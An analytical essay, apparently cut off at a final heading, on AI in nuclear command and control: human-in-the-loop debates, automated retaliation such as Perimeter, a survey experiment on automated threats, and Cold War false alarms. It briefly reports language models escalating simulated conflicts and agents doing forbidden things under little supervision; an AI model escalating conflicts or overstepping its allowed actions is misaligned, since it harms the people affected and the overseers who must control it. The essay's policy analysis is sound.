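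Lin sets out five principles for judging particular uses of AI. People remain the most important part of nuclear command and control. The risks of AI depend on the rest of a country's nuclear posture. International limits on nuclear AI are unlikely, because nobody could verify compliance. Countries can still reduce the risk from their own AI by choosing its uses carefully, and some uses can strengthen human control.

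Lin shows that the software cannot be judged apart from a country's weapons and posture. A country with missiles in silos that an enemy could destroy has a reason to launch on warning. If it gave up those missiles, a false alarm would be less dangerous, whether it came from AI or from a faulty radar. Lin does not recommend giving them up.

To choose between uses, Lin offers six tests. A use is less risky if:

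- mistakes have minor consequences;
- companies are already pursuing something similar;
- people have time to review the output;
- someone can check the output against a known truth;
- the rest of the system can work without the AI;
- there is a way to limit the damage if it fails.

Predictive maintenance, in which software estimates when a part will fail so that a crew can replace it first, does well on these tests. A mistake may cause only a minor inconvenience, and the crew can find out whether the part was worn. Choosing targets long before a war is riskier, but there is time for review, unlike during an attack. When software estimates an adversary's intent, there is no clear truth to check the estimate against.

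Lin thinks a use of AI makes more sense the more tests it passes, but he says the tests have no common scale. If a warning program passed four of them and failed the one about consequences, counting the passes would not settle whether to use it.

The last argument for this view is that people make mistakes too. The United States continuously checks those who work with its nuclear weapons for signs of unreliability, such as money trouble, drug misuse or criminal conduct. Lin suggests that AI could flag worrying reports for a person to review and judge. He also suggests that it could help control access by recognising authorised staff, for example by the way they walk.

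However, human error is not always an argument for using AI. In November 1979, a training tape ended up in a live American warning computer and caused a false alarm. The tape imitated the sensor data of a real attack, and someone had to look beyond that data to see the mistake. Lin therefore believes an AI system combining all the sensors would almost certainly have reported an attack.

### The case from influence over the decision

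Lin concedes the opposing view's main premise, that a human would technically remain in the loop even if warning and advice were fully automated and the leader knew only what the AI system had supplied.

Saltini and Pan (2024) argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that an accidental launch can begin with a mistake made long before a leader has to decide. An AI system might invent a threat, reach a conclusion that nobody can trace, process data that an attacker has altered, or produce advice that does not fit its users' aims. Operators may trust the result too much, or distrust the system so much that they hesitate over a real warning. Because all of this can happen with a human in the loop, Saltini and Pan call the promise to keep one there, on its own, little more than "an illusion of safety".

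AI can influence a leader's beliefs through small choices of wording. Depp and Scharre give an example that supports the critics' case. Suppose a program detects signs that a crew is fueling a missile. An analyst who sees "fueling" on the screen may look for more information. The label "preparing to launch" adds a conclusion about intent that may be wrong, and the analyst may not notice.

AI can also influence which options a leader considers. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Daryl Kimball warns that commanders under pressure may receive menus of responses that leave out creative, human-centred solutions. For example, a menu might list three kinds of strike but omit a telephone call to the other government.

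In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI report, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) worry that operators will, over time, mistake a program's suggestions for their own judgement.

AI may also influence a nuclear decision through software that has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. In the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang describe a crisis in which one side plans a limited conventional attack. Planning software trained on incomplete data might underestimate the danger of escalation and propose a strike on a site that the enemy also uses for nuclear command. The enemy could mistake this for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Its leader would then face a nuclear decision, even if a person had approved the strike and neither side used AI in its nuclear command. The Pentagon's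 plan for connecting its conventional command networks makes this more likely, because it includes links to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) "where appropriate".

The war between India and Pakistan in May 2025 shows how little time such a leader might have. India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Kimball cites the war as a case of an attack on nuclear-related infrastructure with AI-enabled weapons, but Su and colleagues say only that the base was near the command centres. The episode is better evidence about time pressure than about AI, since Pakistan would have had the same doubt about a missile with older guidance. But Su and colleagues infer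 that Pakistan now has a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster.

### Which uses each would restrict

Everyone in the table would restrict AI in some way, and the critics accept some uses, so the two camps do not split neatly into those who would permit AI and those who would ban it.

| Who | Would allow or encourage | Would restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | Sorting data, decision support led by people, detecting network intrusions | Any AI that makes the decision itself |
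| Depp and Scharre | Better warning and intelligence analysis, with clear human roles | Automated retaliation; nuclear weapons on drones designed to return to base |
| Lin | Maintenance, planning before a conflict, staff vetting, access control | Uses that fail most of his tests, such as judging intent in a hurry |
| Saltini and Pan | Any mix of systems that keeps the risk of accidental launch below an agreed limit | Any high-risk use that pushes the total above the limit |
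| Klare and Liang | Modern NC3 equipment with the existing human checks and better cybersecurity | Direct links from early warning to launch command; unnecessary new software in NC3 |
| Su and colleagues | Maintaining the stockpile, detecting illicit nuclear activity | Autonomous nuclear weapon systems; high-risk AI that does not meet stricter standards |

The clearest ban that Su and colleagues propose is on weapons that would carry nuclear warheads without a crew or operator in control. It would also cover platforms that can carry either conventional or nuclear arms, so that states could not evade it by relabelling them. It would not cover advisory software, the subject of much of their report. For that software they suggest testing, regular review, stricter rules for riskier systems and a way to shut a system down. They consider blanket bans unlikely because states want the advantages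 AI may bring.

Klare and Liang would restrict AI further in early warning. They consider it premature to rely on AI there even for recognising patterns, because developers have almost no data from real nuclear operations and would have to train it on simulations. They also want what they call a firebreak, which would require a person to carry the result from the warning system into the separate system that authorises nuclear use. This would stop a software fault from leading directly to a launch order, but it would not stop a person from passing on a false warning that they believed. Kimball has since proposed an automated firebreak that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation.

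Saltini and Pan model their proposal on the regulation of nuclear power stations. American regulators at first prescribed particular safety equipment, and later also set results that operators had to achieve by whatever means worked. By 1986 they had set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. Saltini and Pan suggest that nuclear-armed states agree on a similar limit for accidental launches, for example one in ten million per year. Each state would then estimate how likely its combination of people, AI and older equipment was to fail. If the estimate exceeded the limit, the state would have to improve its safeguards or remove the riskiest uses of AI.

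Suppose, for illustration, that software falsely reports an attack once in ten years, that backup systems miss one in 100 of these errors, and that officers who check the original data miss one in 100 of those that get through. A false warning would then reach the leader about once in 100,000 years. To stay within the limit, the leader would have to reject 99 out of every 100 of those warnings. If the officers trusted the software and checked nothing, they would still be in the loop, but false warnings would reach the leader 100 times as often.

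The method is weakest on the most disputed points. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these techniques struggle with human behaviour and organisational culture, and that states may find they cannot measure the risk with confidence. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control alone guarantees. That is reasonable, but a government that wanted a particular system could choose optimistic figures for how its officers would perform, and outsiders would have trouble proving those figures wrong.

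### Shanahan's middle position

Shanahan agrees with parts of both views. He expects militaries to keep adopting AI for its promised speed and accuracy, and he does not want to stop them. He thinks it can add clear value with little risk in warhead design, weapon safety and security, and scientific research. He also quotes Cotton's Senate testimony as an example of the public commitment to human control that leaders should make.

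But he thinks that significantly shortening the time for nuclear decisions, or reducing human involvement in a launch, would probably do more harm than good. He also thinks that a rule against automated launch, though relatively easy to write, would miss subtler dangers. An error in one AI model could spread to others that rely on its output. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many conventional and intelligence systems feed into the wider network, so AI would still influence NC3 even if it were kept out of the NC3 systems themselves.

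He thinks large language models are a more immediate risk than their distance from the weapons suggests. He wrote that the models of September 2025 were too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Newer models may be better, but an analyst would still need evidence that they were good enough for this work. He is also wary of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks across several systems with little or no supervision. Telling an agent what to do is much easier than making sure it never does something forbidden.

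Shanahan wants military and intelligence leaders to study these risks before a crisis. They would trace how AI in conventional systems could affect nuclear decisions, from the most likely route to the most dangerous, and have teams try to make the systems fail. If the combined effects proved too dangerous, he thinks governments should restrict or prohibit the uses responsible. He agrees with the critics about the risks but would leave most restrictions until the studies are done. However, agencies are already trying out language models and may come to depend on them before the studies are finished.

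He also admits that no current model or simulation can capture all of nuclear command during a real crisis. This is also a problem for Saltini and Pan, because a state could hardly calculate its total risk of accidental launch without such a model.

### How the two sides answer each other

A defender of AI advice can reply that leaders have always depended on others for their information. Officers decide what to report, planners write options in advance, and conventional software already processes the radar data. Lin describes AI as another way of programming computers, and the nuclear system already uses computers everywhere. On this view, removing AI would not make the president any freer, because staff and older programs would shape the decision instead.

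The critics' best answer comes from another point in Lin's article. An engineer can, at least in principle, trace how conventional software gets from input to output, but the inner workings of an advanced machine-learning system are generally incomprehensible to people. A president can also ask an officer why they believe an attack is under way and judge the answer. A program may produce an explanation too, but the president would have little way to tell whether it was the real reason.

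The two sides also draw opposite lessons from low-risk uses. Lin thinks predictive maintenance lets the military learn safely before it tries anything more serious. Klare and Liang fear that success in maintenance, logistics and communications will create irrational optimism about nuclear operations. Their argument is stronger for attack warning. Maintenance software can learn from many real cases because parts wear out all the time, but no country has ever detected a large nuclear missile attack. Success in maintenance is therefore weak evidence that software would recognise such an attack.

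Both sides cite competition between states. Cotton points out that adversaries are improving their own AI and wants the United States to stay ahead. Su and colleagues see the fear of falling behind as a danger in itself, because it pushes states to adopt systems they do not fully understand. Both can be right, since a state may have good reason to keep up with its rivals even though all of them would be safer if they moved more slowly.

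Lin thinks an agreement to address the problem is beyond reach. Satellites could show missile silos and submarines under construction, but not what a program does, and a determined state could easily disguise its code from inspectors. Saltini and Pan accept that fixed rules about AI would be extremely hard to verify, so they prefer broad safety goals. But their numerical limit would hardly be easier to check from outside, because the calculation depends on how each state arranges its most secret systems.

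Cotton acknowledges the risks that worry the critics. In the speech in which he promoted AI, he also called for research into errors that spread between models, unexpected behaviour and the indirect use of AI in nuclear decisions. He wants this research done while adoption goes ahead. Klare and Liang want Congress to ensure that officials assess the risks before adoption, because they expect the incentives to favour automating first. In practice, much of the disagreement is over who must prove their case before a system enters service.

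### The questions on which they part

AI advice leaves officers and leaders in control if they can spot and reject a confident but false warning in the time they have. If they usually defer to the system, their final choice is close to a formality. A general habit of distrust would not solve the problem, because they would also have to accept true warnings.

Cotton's case depends on AI producing better assessments than today's staff and software in a real crisis, when data may be missing or an enemy may have tampered with them. The critics doubt that anyone can show this in advance, because there are so few real cases to learn from. Even an accurate program might do harm if people used it for questions about intent that it could not answer.

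Cotton told the Senate that authority and accountability rest with humans, while Kimball finds no agreed mechanisms for accountability among states. Naming a responsible officer does little to establish accountability if that officer had no way of discovering an error, or if no outside body can examine what happened.

A government could test its own officers and software to check that humans are really in control, even if foreign inspectors never could. If only the government can run such tests, it may learn whether its safeguards work, but its rivals will still have to take its word for it.

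## Whether a machine may be given the judgement at all

A few American analysts want software that could retaliate without a new decision by the president. They argue that a leader can decide in advance and let a machine carry out the decision. The Soviet Union once built a system that partly automated retaliation. Opponents argue that a person must judge at the time, knowing the facts of the actual attack. Shanahan, one of these opponents, wants launch decisions to remain solely with human leaders.

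This dispute is partly about deterrence, because a threat that nobody can call off may frighten an enemy more. It is also about the moral question of whether human judgement matters for its own sake or only because it prevents mistakes. In the latter case, a sufficiently reliable machine could replace it.

### What Perimeter automated

The Soviet Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American attack killed the country's leaders. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone had activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was no link, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected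 bunker.

On this account, the machinery determined whether a nuclear attack had happened and whether any leader could still respond. People decided when to turn the system on and, at the end, whether to fire.

Other accounts leave out the official in the bunker. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes a system that would launch all remaining Soviet missiles directly in response to sensor readings. War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* describes one that, on losing contact with the leadership, would launch special missiles to transmit authorisation codes to the nuclear forces, which would then fire. The difference matters for the moral question, because Perimeter had a human in the loop only if the official could decline to launch. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said the system was still on "combat duty",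 and a former commander, Viktor Yesin, later said it was functioning and had been improved. It is unclear from either remark whether a person still makes the last decision.

Perimeter may have made a launch on a false warning less likely. Leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait to see whether any warheads exploded. The system itself also required an explosion, so a false radar track alone could not have set it off.

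### The proposal for an American system

Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand* reproduces a 2019 article by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two deterrence specialists who taught in Air Force programmes. They argue that new weapons leave presidents even less time to respond than existing long-range missiles do. They quote an engineer at the research organisation RAND who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Low-flying cruise missiles that are hard to detect could also destroy parts of the command network before a president gave any order.

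They consider three other options. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains, and respond afterwards, but it would have to accept many American deaths and perhaps the loss of its leaders. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike, which they call antithetical to American values. Or it could place fast missiles near its adversaries, in the hope that shared danger would push everyone towards arms control, but this would fail if a single nuclear power refused to take part.

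Their fourth option is a command system based on AI. The president would approve responses beforehand, and software would detect an attack, choose a suitable response and direct the forces. This would delegate more than Perimeter did, because the software would assess the incoming attack and choose the reply.

The article is more cautious than its title. Lowther and McGiffin write that the United States "may need" such a system, admit AI's failures are numerous, and say their main concern is the shrinking time rather than any particular remedy. They also point out that a program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but there is no such way to practise nuclear war.

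The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) summed up the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. That October, in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) acknowledged that most of the reaction had been critical and said the proposal's provocative title was meant to draw readers in. Another reply, in War on the Rocks, complained that the public debate consisted largely of *Terminator* images and exasperated tweets.

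Five years later, Lowther and McGiffin described the human role in more detail. Soon after an election, the president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would speed up warning and show the president the earlier choice that best matched the attack. In automatic mode, it would find the closest match and authorise the response itself. A president could switch to automatic during a crisis and tell the adversary they had done so. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before an assessment moved forward, and if they disagreed, people would step in.

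The two therefore deny that they would give AI the authority to decide. They have a point about preparation. They write that presidents do not take part in the regular command exercises, so a president would face the decision for the first time in a real attack. A choice made over several days in peacetime could well be wiser than one made in a few minutes during an attack.

But finding the closest match is also a judgement. Suppose a rebellious Russian commander fires one missile while the government in Moscow calls Washington to explain. The software could identify the missile correctly and match it to a response that the president had chosen for a deliberate attack. Having a human step in when the algorithms disagree would not help, because in this case they would all agree. If they did disagree, someone would have to decide with even less time left.

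Horowitz (2026) also gives a reason to reconsider the first option, arguing that the more confident nuclear states are that they could retaliate after a first strike, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation. A submarine that survives at sea does not need its orders within six minutes. Someone would still have to be alive to give them, but a state can prepare for that by passing authority to a surviving official, as Perimeter apparently did.

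### How people respond to an automated threat

Lowther and McGiffin assume that an adversary would take an automatic response more seriously. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz tested a related idea. A leader who threatens to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is threatening something close to suicide, so the opponent may not believe the threat. A computer takes the consequences into account only if it has been programmed to. Turning on an automated system might therefore work like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

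The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence confirm the order in both versions. In the second, they also confirm that the AI system is on.

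The survey company Prolific recruited 800 British citizens in September 2023 and about 1,060 more in February 2024, and each person read one version. The second survey left out a blunt sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because its wording might have exaggerated the effect. In October 2024 the polling company YouGov showed both versions, in random order, to 117 members of parliament (MPs).

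| Sample | Estimated chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO acted | Support for NATO action | Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Lower; 20 per cent strongly opposed action, against 10.9 per cent without automation | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 citizens, 2024 | Higher | Lower, but the difference was not statistically significant | Higher |
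| 117 MPs, 2024 | About 39 per cent in both versions | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

In the first survey, between 42 and 47 per cent of respondents still supported military action despite the automation. Automation also did not increase their sense of threat from Russia, their support for military spending or their opposition to nuclear disarmament. The researchers had expected all three to rise, which might discourage a state from making an automated threat, but feelings about Russia were already so strong that there was little room for change.

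Oddly, the MPs were less willing to fight an automated opponent even though they did not think it more likely to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome, or that automation gave them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. They did not test either explanation. The MPs had also read both versions and could see that automation was the difference between them, which may have influenced some answers, although earlier research supports such designs.

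*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a commentary published that August (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), introduces the result by saying that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. The MPs, who are closest to the people who would decide, were more willing to back down but did not find automated threats more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz's journal article is more careful and concludes that the MPs' estimates make the incentive to automate somewhat limited.

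The experiment gives Lowther and McGiffin only indirect support. It concerned an aggressor trying to keep other countries out of a conventional war, while Lowther and McGiffin want to deter a nuclear attack on the United States. Schwartz and Horowitz leave that kind of deterrence to later research and do not recommend that any state build such a system. Their respondents also knew that the machine was on, but a real adversary probably would not, because it could not easily verify this.

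### Kavka's paradox

Even if a threat works, it may be wrong to carry it out. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the American philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a defender who can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, and whose retaliation would kill a great many innocent people. If the attack came anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because the threat would already have failed and killing the other side's civilians would not bring anyone back.

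Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention to do something that it would be wrong to do. This contradicts the familiar principle that it is wrong to intend what you know to be wrong. The principle usually works because the main danger of a bad intention is that someone will act on it. A deterrent intention also affects the enemy, and if it succeeds, there is never an occasion to act on it.

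A good leader who knows that retaliation would be wrong, and who expects to act rationally when the time comes, may be unable to intend it sincerely. A bluff might work, but the enemy might see through it. Kavka concluded that it could be right for such leaders to corrupt themselves by becoming people who would retaliate.

Automating retaliation removes the leader's chance to refuse it. When people control the weapons, threatening and retaliating are separate acts, with the enemy's attack between them, and a leader can make the threat but refuse to carry it out. Turning on a machine seems to be an easier way for a leader to make the threat and stay decent, but if deterrence fails, that act leads to the killing that Kavka thought wrong.

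The leader can then no longer say they only made a threat. They have to justify the whole gamble, including the chance of killing millions of people for no purpose. The gamble might be justifiable if it made an attack much less likely and the machine almost never fired by mistake. But it is harder to justify than the threat in Kavka's case, where the defender could still spare the innocent.

An override would make the system less dangerous by giving the leader the second choice back, but it would also weaken the threat, because an enemy who knew about it could hope that the leader would use it.

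A state might instead let others suspect that it had automated its response. Schwartz and Horowitz think that even uncertainty about whether a system is active could make a threat more credible. If they are right, a state could get some of the deterrent effect without the machine, which would weaken the moral case for turning one on. Their experiment did not test this, because both versions presented the threat as confirmed.

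### Hesitation and refusal

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, argues for preserving the chance to hold back in *Survival* (2026), the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies. According to a summary by the Russian-language outlet RTVI, he draws on the strategists Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling to argue that deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation. He thinks people's doubt, fear and caution have kept deterrence stable, though they may look like defects in a command system. One of his examples is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's missile warning to be false and did not report it.

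Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the IAEA, makes a similar argument in an interview with Deen, in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making*. He values the ability to pause, consult advisers and choose restraint "even under pressure or attack". By including attack, he extends the argument beyond false alarms. By Kavka's reasoning, a leader who hesitates after a real attack and never retaliates has also spared innocent people. The harm comes earlier, if an enemy expects hesitation and is therefore more willing to strike.

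Orlando concedes that an attacker who suspects an automatic response, free of human conscience, will be less likely to attack. He compares this to the "madman theory", under which a leader gains from seeming irrational. He still concludes that putting AI into the decision would not make nuclear powers more secure. The two claims are consistent if suspicion alone deters attackers, since an actual machine would then mostly add the risk of a mistaken launch.

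His evidence about AI is weaker than his argument about people. RTVI reports that he relies partly on GPT-4's inability to explain its reasoning and on CAPTCHA tests. Both concern limits of particular technology that newer systems may not share. He also cites research in which language models escalated simulated conflicts, even from neutral starting points. This research is more relevant, but a language model in a simulation is very different from the narrow matching software that Lowther and McGiffin propose.

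Human psychology has also created nuclear danger. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Paul, 2026) cites the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as a case in which misperception and rigid assumptions brought nuclear states close to catastrophe. Fear can make one leader wait and another fire first. The famous near misses are a biased sample, because we remember the people who hesitated and were right, while a wrong decision might have left few people to remember it.

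A related argument is that a person can refuse. A president can decline to retaliate, and the officers who transmit and execute an order can disobey it. They can accept that the order is genuine and the warning true and still think that firing would be wrong. Software can withhold a launch only under conditions its designers planned for, such as a disagreement between two sensors. In an automated system, nobody can refuse to fire because it would be wrong once the attack has begun.

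But refusal is an unreliable safeguard. Military training is largely meant to make people carry out orders, and a crew that believed its country was under attack might be especially willing to fire. Officers who are independent enough to disobey a bad order can also act without orders. Schwartz and Horowitz note this danger in plans that give lower-level commanders authority over nuclear weapons. A machine would remove the risk of a rogue officer, but also the chance that an officer would refuse to fire. An attacker who got into its software could also create a new risk of unauthorised launch.

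### Understanding what the order means

Another objection, which would hold even if people never refused, is that nobody may order killing on this scale without understanding what it means, and that a machine cannot understand it. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, an essay on AI and nuclear targeting, takes this view, arguing that AI "currently cannot, and must not" replace judgement based on values when lives and civilisation are at stake. Celeo Ramirez argues in a blog post that a leader may regard using nuclear weapons as morally forbidden (the nuclear taboo), whereas an AI system only pursues the objective it has been given.

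The objection assumes that a morally serious person treats each death as a reason against firing, and may rule out some acts whatever the benefit. A program can subtract estimated deaths from a score, but on this view it does not recognise why they matter. The moral critics find this indifference intolerable. Schwartz and Horowitz start from much the same fact about computers, but suggest that it might make an automated threat convincing.

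One serious difficulty with the argument is that people do not always meet its standard. A panicking or cruel president may give no thought to the victims, and people die even when the order was carefully considered. Critics can answer that a callous president deserves blame for failing in a duty, which a machine does not have. That is a reason to want a person who can answer for the decision, but it does not show that the person would decide better.

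Second, the word "currently" leaves room for change. *AI In The Line Of Fire* itself describes a future kind of AI that would combine ethical reasoning with legal rules. Discussing the value of life convincingly would not prove that such software understood it, and no agreed test exists for that understanding. But if a machine did understand the value of life, "cannot" would no longer apply, and "must not" would need another justification.

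Lowther and McGiffin could also reply that the president supplies the understanding in advance. That reply works only if a person can fully judge an act before knowing its circumstances. In January, the president can understand what a nuclear strike does to a city, but cannot know that the attack in June will come from a rebellious commander or that the enemy's government will fall an hour later. If understanding must include those facts, the president cannot supply it in advance.

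Public opinion does not settle the issue either. Surveys often find opposition to autonomous weapons in general, but *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that experiments in the United States suggest support depends on context. Some people who say a machine should never kill may really be worried that it will hit the wrong target, and might change their minds if it were accurate.

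### If the machine made fewer mistakes

The strongest reply to all these objections is that a person's errors can also start a nuclear war. *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (Rautenbach, 2022) argues that machine learning could reduce human error and bias in a crisis, when the danger is greatest. It also warns that the technology's limitations could raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning". But if a machine did err less often, insisting on a human decision would mean accepting more mistaken launches, and the people killed in them would have had no say.

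Human hesitation is not a separate reason to prefer a human to a more accurate machine. If hesitation prevents mistakes, a fair comparison of error rates already includes that benefit. Someone who preferred the less accurate human would have to believe that human judgement was worth some number of lives. That belief may be plausible when a court decides one person's case, but it is very hard to defend when millions could die.

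But error rates count only launches against attacks that never happened. They leave out retaliation after a real attack, which Kavka also thought would be wrong. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a human-controlled system would launch by mistake once in 10,000 years and a machine once in 100,000. Suppose also that a real attack would come once in 1,000 years, that a human leader would retaliate half the time and the machine always, and that every mistaken launch would bring a counterstrike.

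Over 100,000 years, the human system would produce 10 mistaken launches, 10 counterstrikes, 100 real attacks and 50 retaliations, a total of 170 nuclear strikes. The machine would produce one mistaken launch, one counterstrike, 100 real attacks and 100 retaliations, a total of 202. It would cause more destruction even though it made a tenth as many mistakes. To result in fewer strikes than the human system, it would have to deter more than 16 of the 100 attacks.

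With different figures, the machine could easily come out ahead. If human leaders almost always retaliated, for example, its accuracy would count for more. But the example shows that accuracy alone cannot justify automated retaliation. Its defenders also need evidence that it deters nuclear attacks, which the British experiment does not provide. And with so few real cases to learn from, no one can confidently measure how often such a system would fire by mistake.

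The argument from refusal is therefore stronger than the argument from hesitation. A person may decide that even a correct warning does not justify a nuclear reply, and no improvement in the warning makes that decision unnecessary.

### Whether the objections reach advice

Most opponents of automated launch would allow AI to advise. Orlando accepts its use for analysing data, for intelligence and for making systems more reliable. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that researchers and policymakers have fixated on the fear of AI launching weapons and neglected more realistic threats.

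Kavka's problem hardly applies to advice, because a leader who has received a recommendation can still hold back. The reply about accuracy is also much stronger for advice, since better warning could prevent mistaken launches without committing anyone to retaliate.

The objection about understanding also applies to advice, though less strongly. *AI In The Line Of Fire* opens with a fictional system called Prometheus, which advises a president to explode a tactical nuclear weapon under the sea as a demonstration. It predicts a 73.7 per cent chance of deterring the enemy, a 14.2 per cent risk of escalation and no civilian deaths. The defence minister objects that the country has never crossed this line, which none of the three figures reflects. The president can refuse, but whoever chose what Prometheus would measure has already left one of the main moral considerations out of the recommendation.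 People could correct this by stating what the figures omit, or by having software present the evidence and leaving the recommendation to an adviser.

Lowther and McGiffin's manual mode shows how little advice may differ from automation. The president would still decide whether to launch, but with missiles apparently on the way and a few minutes left, the software would show them the option closest to the one they had chosen in peacetime. To reject it, they would have to overrule both the software's assessment of the attack and their own earlier decision.

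## Whether people can overrule a machine's warning

Between 1960 and 1983, American and Soviet officers rejected several false reports of nuclear attack, usually because they could check them against other information, such as a second sensor or the day's political news. But there are few such cases, and none involved a real attack. Experiments on how people treat a machine's advice provide some further evidence, although the participants were identifying pictures of aircraft in a survey.

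### The false alarms of 1960 to 1983

On 5 October 1960, signals from a radar at Thule in Greenland indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, according to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015). The radar had picked up the moon rising over Norway. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* adds that the report put NORAD on its highest alert. One reason to doubt the warning, independent of the radar, was that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. Officers soon understood that the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The 99.9 per cent figure was worthless because the system's designers had evidently not allowed for echoes from the moon.

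On 3 October 1979, a radar on the American west coast detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit, and the warning system reported it as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom had no sensor data of his own. He later told Brzezinski that he had wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

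The alarm of 9 November 1979 was more convincing. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the software got into the live warning display. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes how it imitated an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. More than 200 submarine-launched missiles appeared to be on their way.

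In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded a memo in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to Carter how officers had caught the false alarm. Some sensor data reached other command posts without passing through NORAD's computers. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. Officers in the Pentagon's war room and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed the mismatch within a minute. An emergency conference dismissed the warning in under six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to become confident that there was no attack.

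Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off during the alarm, but the president was not aboard. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces reacted. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised their alert level. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, while the New York Times reported a low-level alert at missile bases. Brown was writing confidentially within two weeks of the event, which supports his version, but he was also defending his own department.

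In a well-known story, Odom woke Brzezinski to report about 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say the alarm was false. The story comes second-hand from the memoir of Robert Gates, a former CIA director, and is hard to reconcile with Brown's timeline.

Brown praised the staff and prohibited connecting the test computer to the live system without advance warning. His memo is also relevant to Lin's belief that an AI system combining all the sensors would almost certainly have reported an attack in 1979. A program that read only NORAD's processed picture would probably have done so, but one that also received the direct satellite and radar feeds would have had the same evidence of a mistake that the officers had.

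In May and June 1980, a fault in a NORAD communications computer caused three more alarms. The computer constantly tested the lines to the other command posts by sending messages with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. The fault turned some of the zeros into twos. The first alarm, on 28 May, lasted six seconds.

The second, on 3 June, lasted about half an hour. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, says SAC's screens showed two missiles, then 200, and after six minutes 2,020. The Pentagon's screens showed nothing for twelve minutes, then 200 missiles, and later 220 more that had supposedly already landed. Officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, gives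 the officers' reasons. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow a plausible pattern for an attack, and the command posts were seeing different things.

SAC's bomber crews still started their engines in case they had to escape an attack, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. On 6 June, the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see such an alert and respond with one of their own, an American defence official could not promise that they wouldn't.

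In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre when a siren sounded and the word "launch" lit up on a red screen. The system eventually reported five American missiles. Petrov could not see why the United States would start a nuclear war with only five, so he told his headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. By his own later account, about 23 minutes passed before he could be sure the alarm was false, and his superiors then reprimanded him for gaps in his logbook. His reasoning depended on the small number of missiles, so he might have believed a false report of 500.

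### What the record can prove

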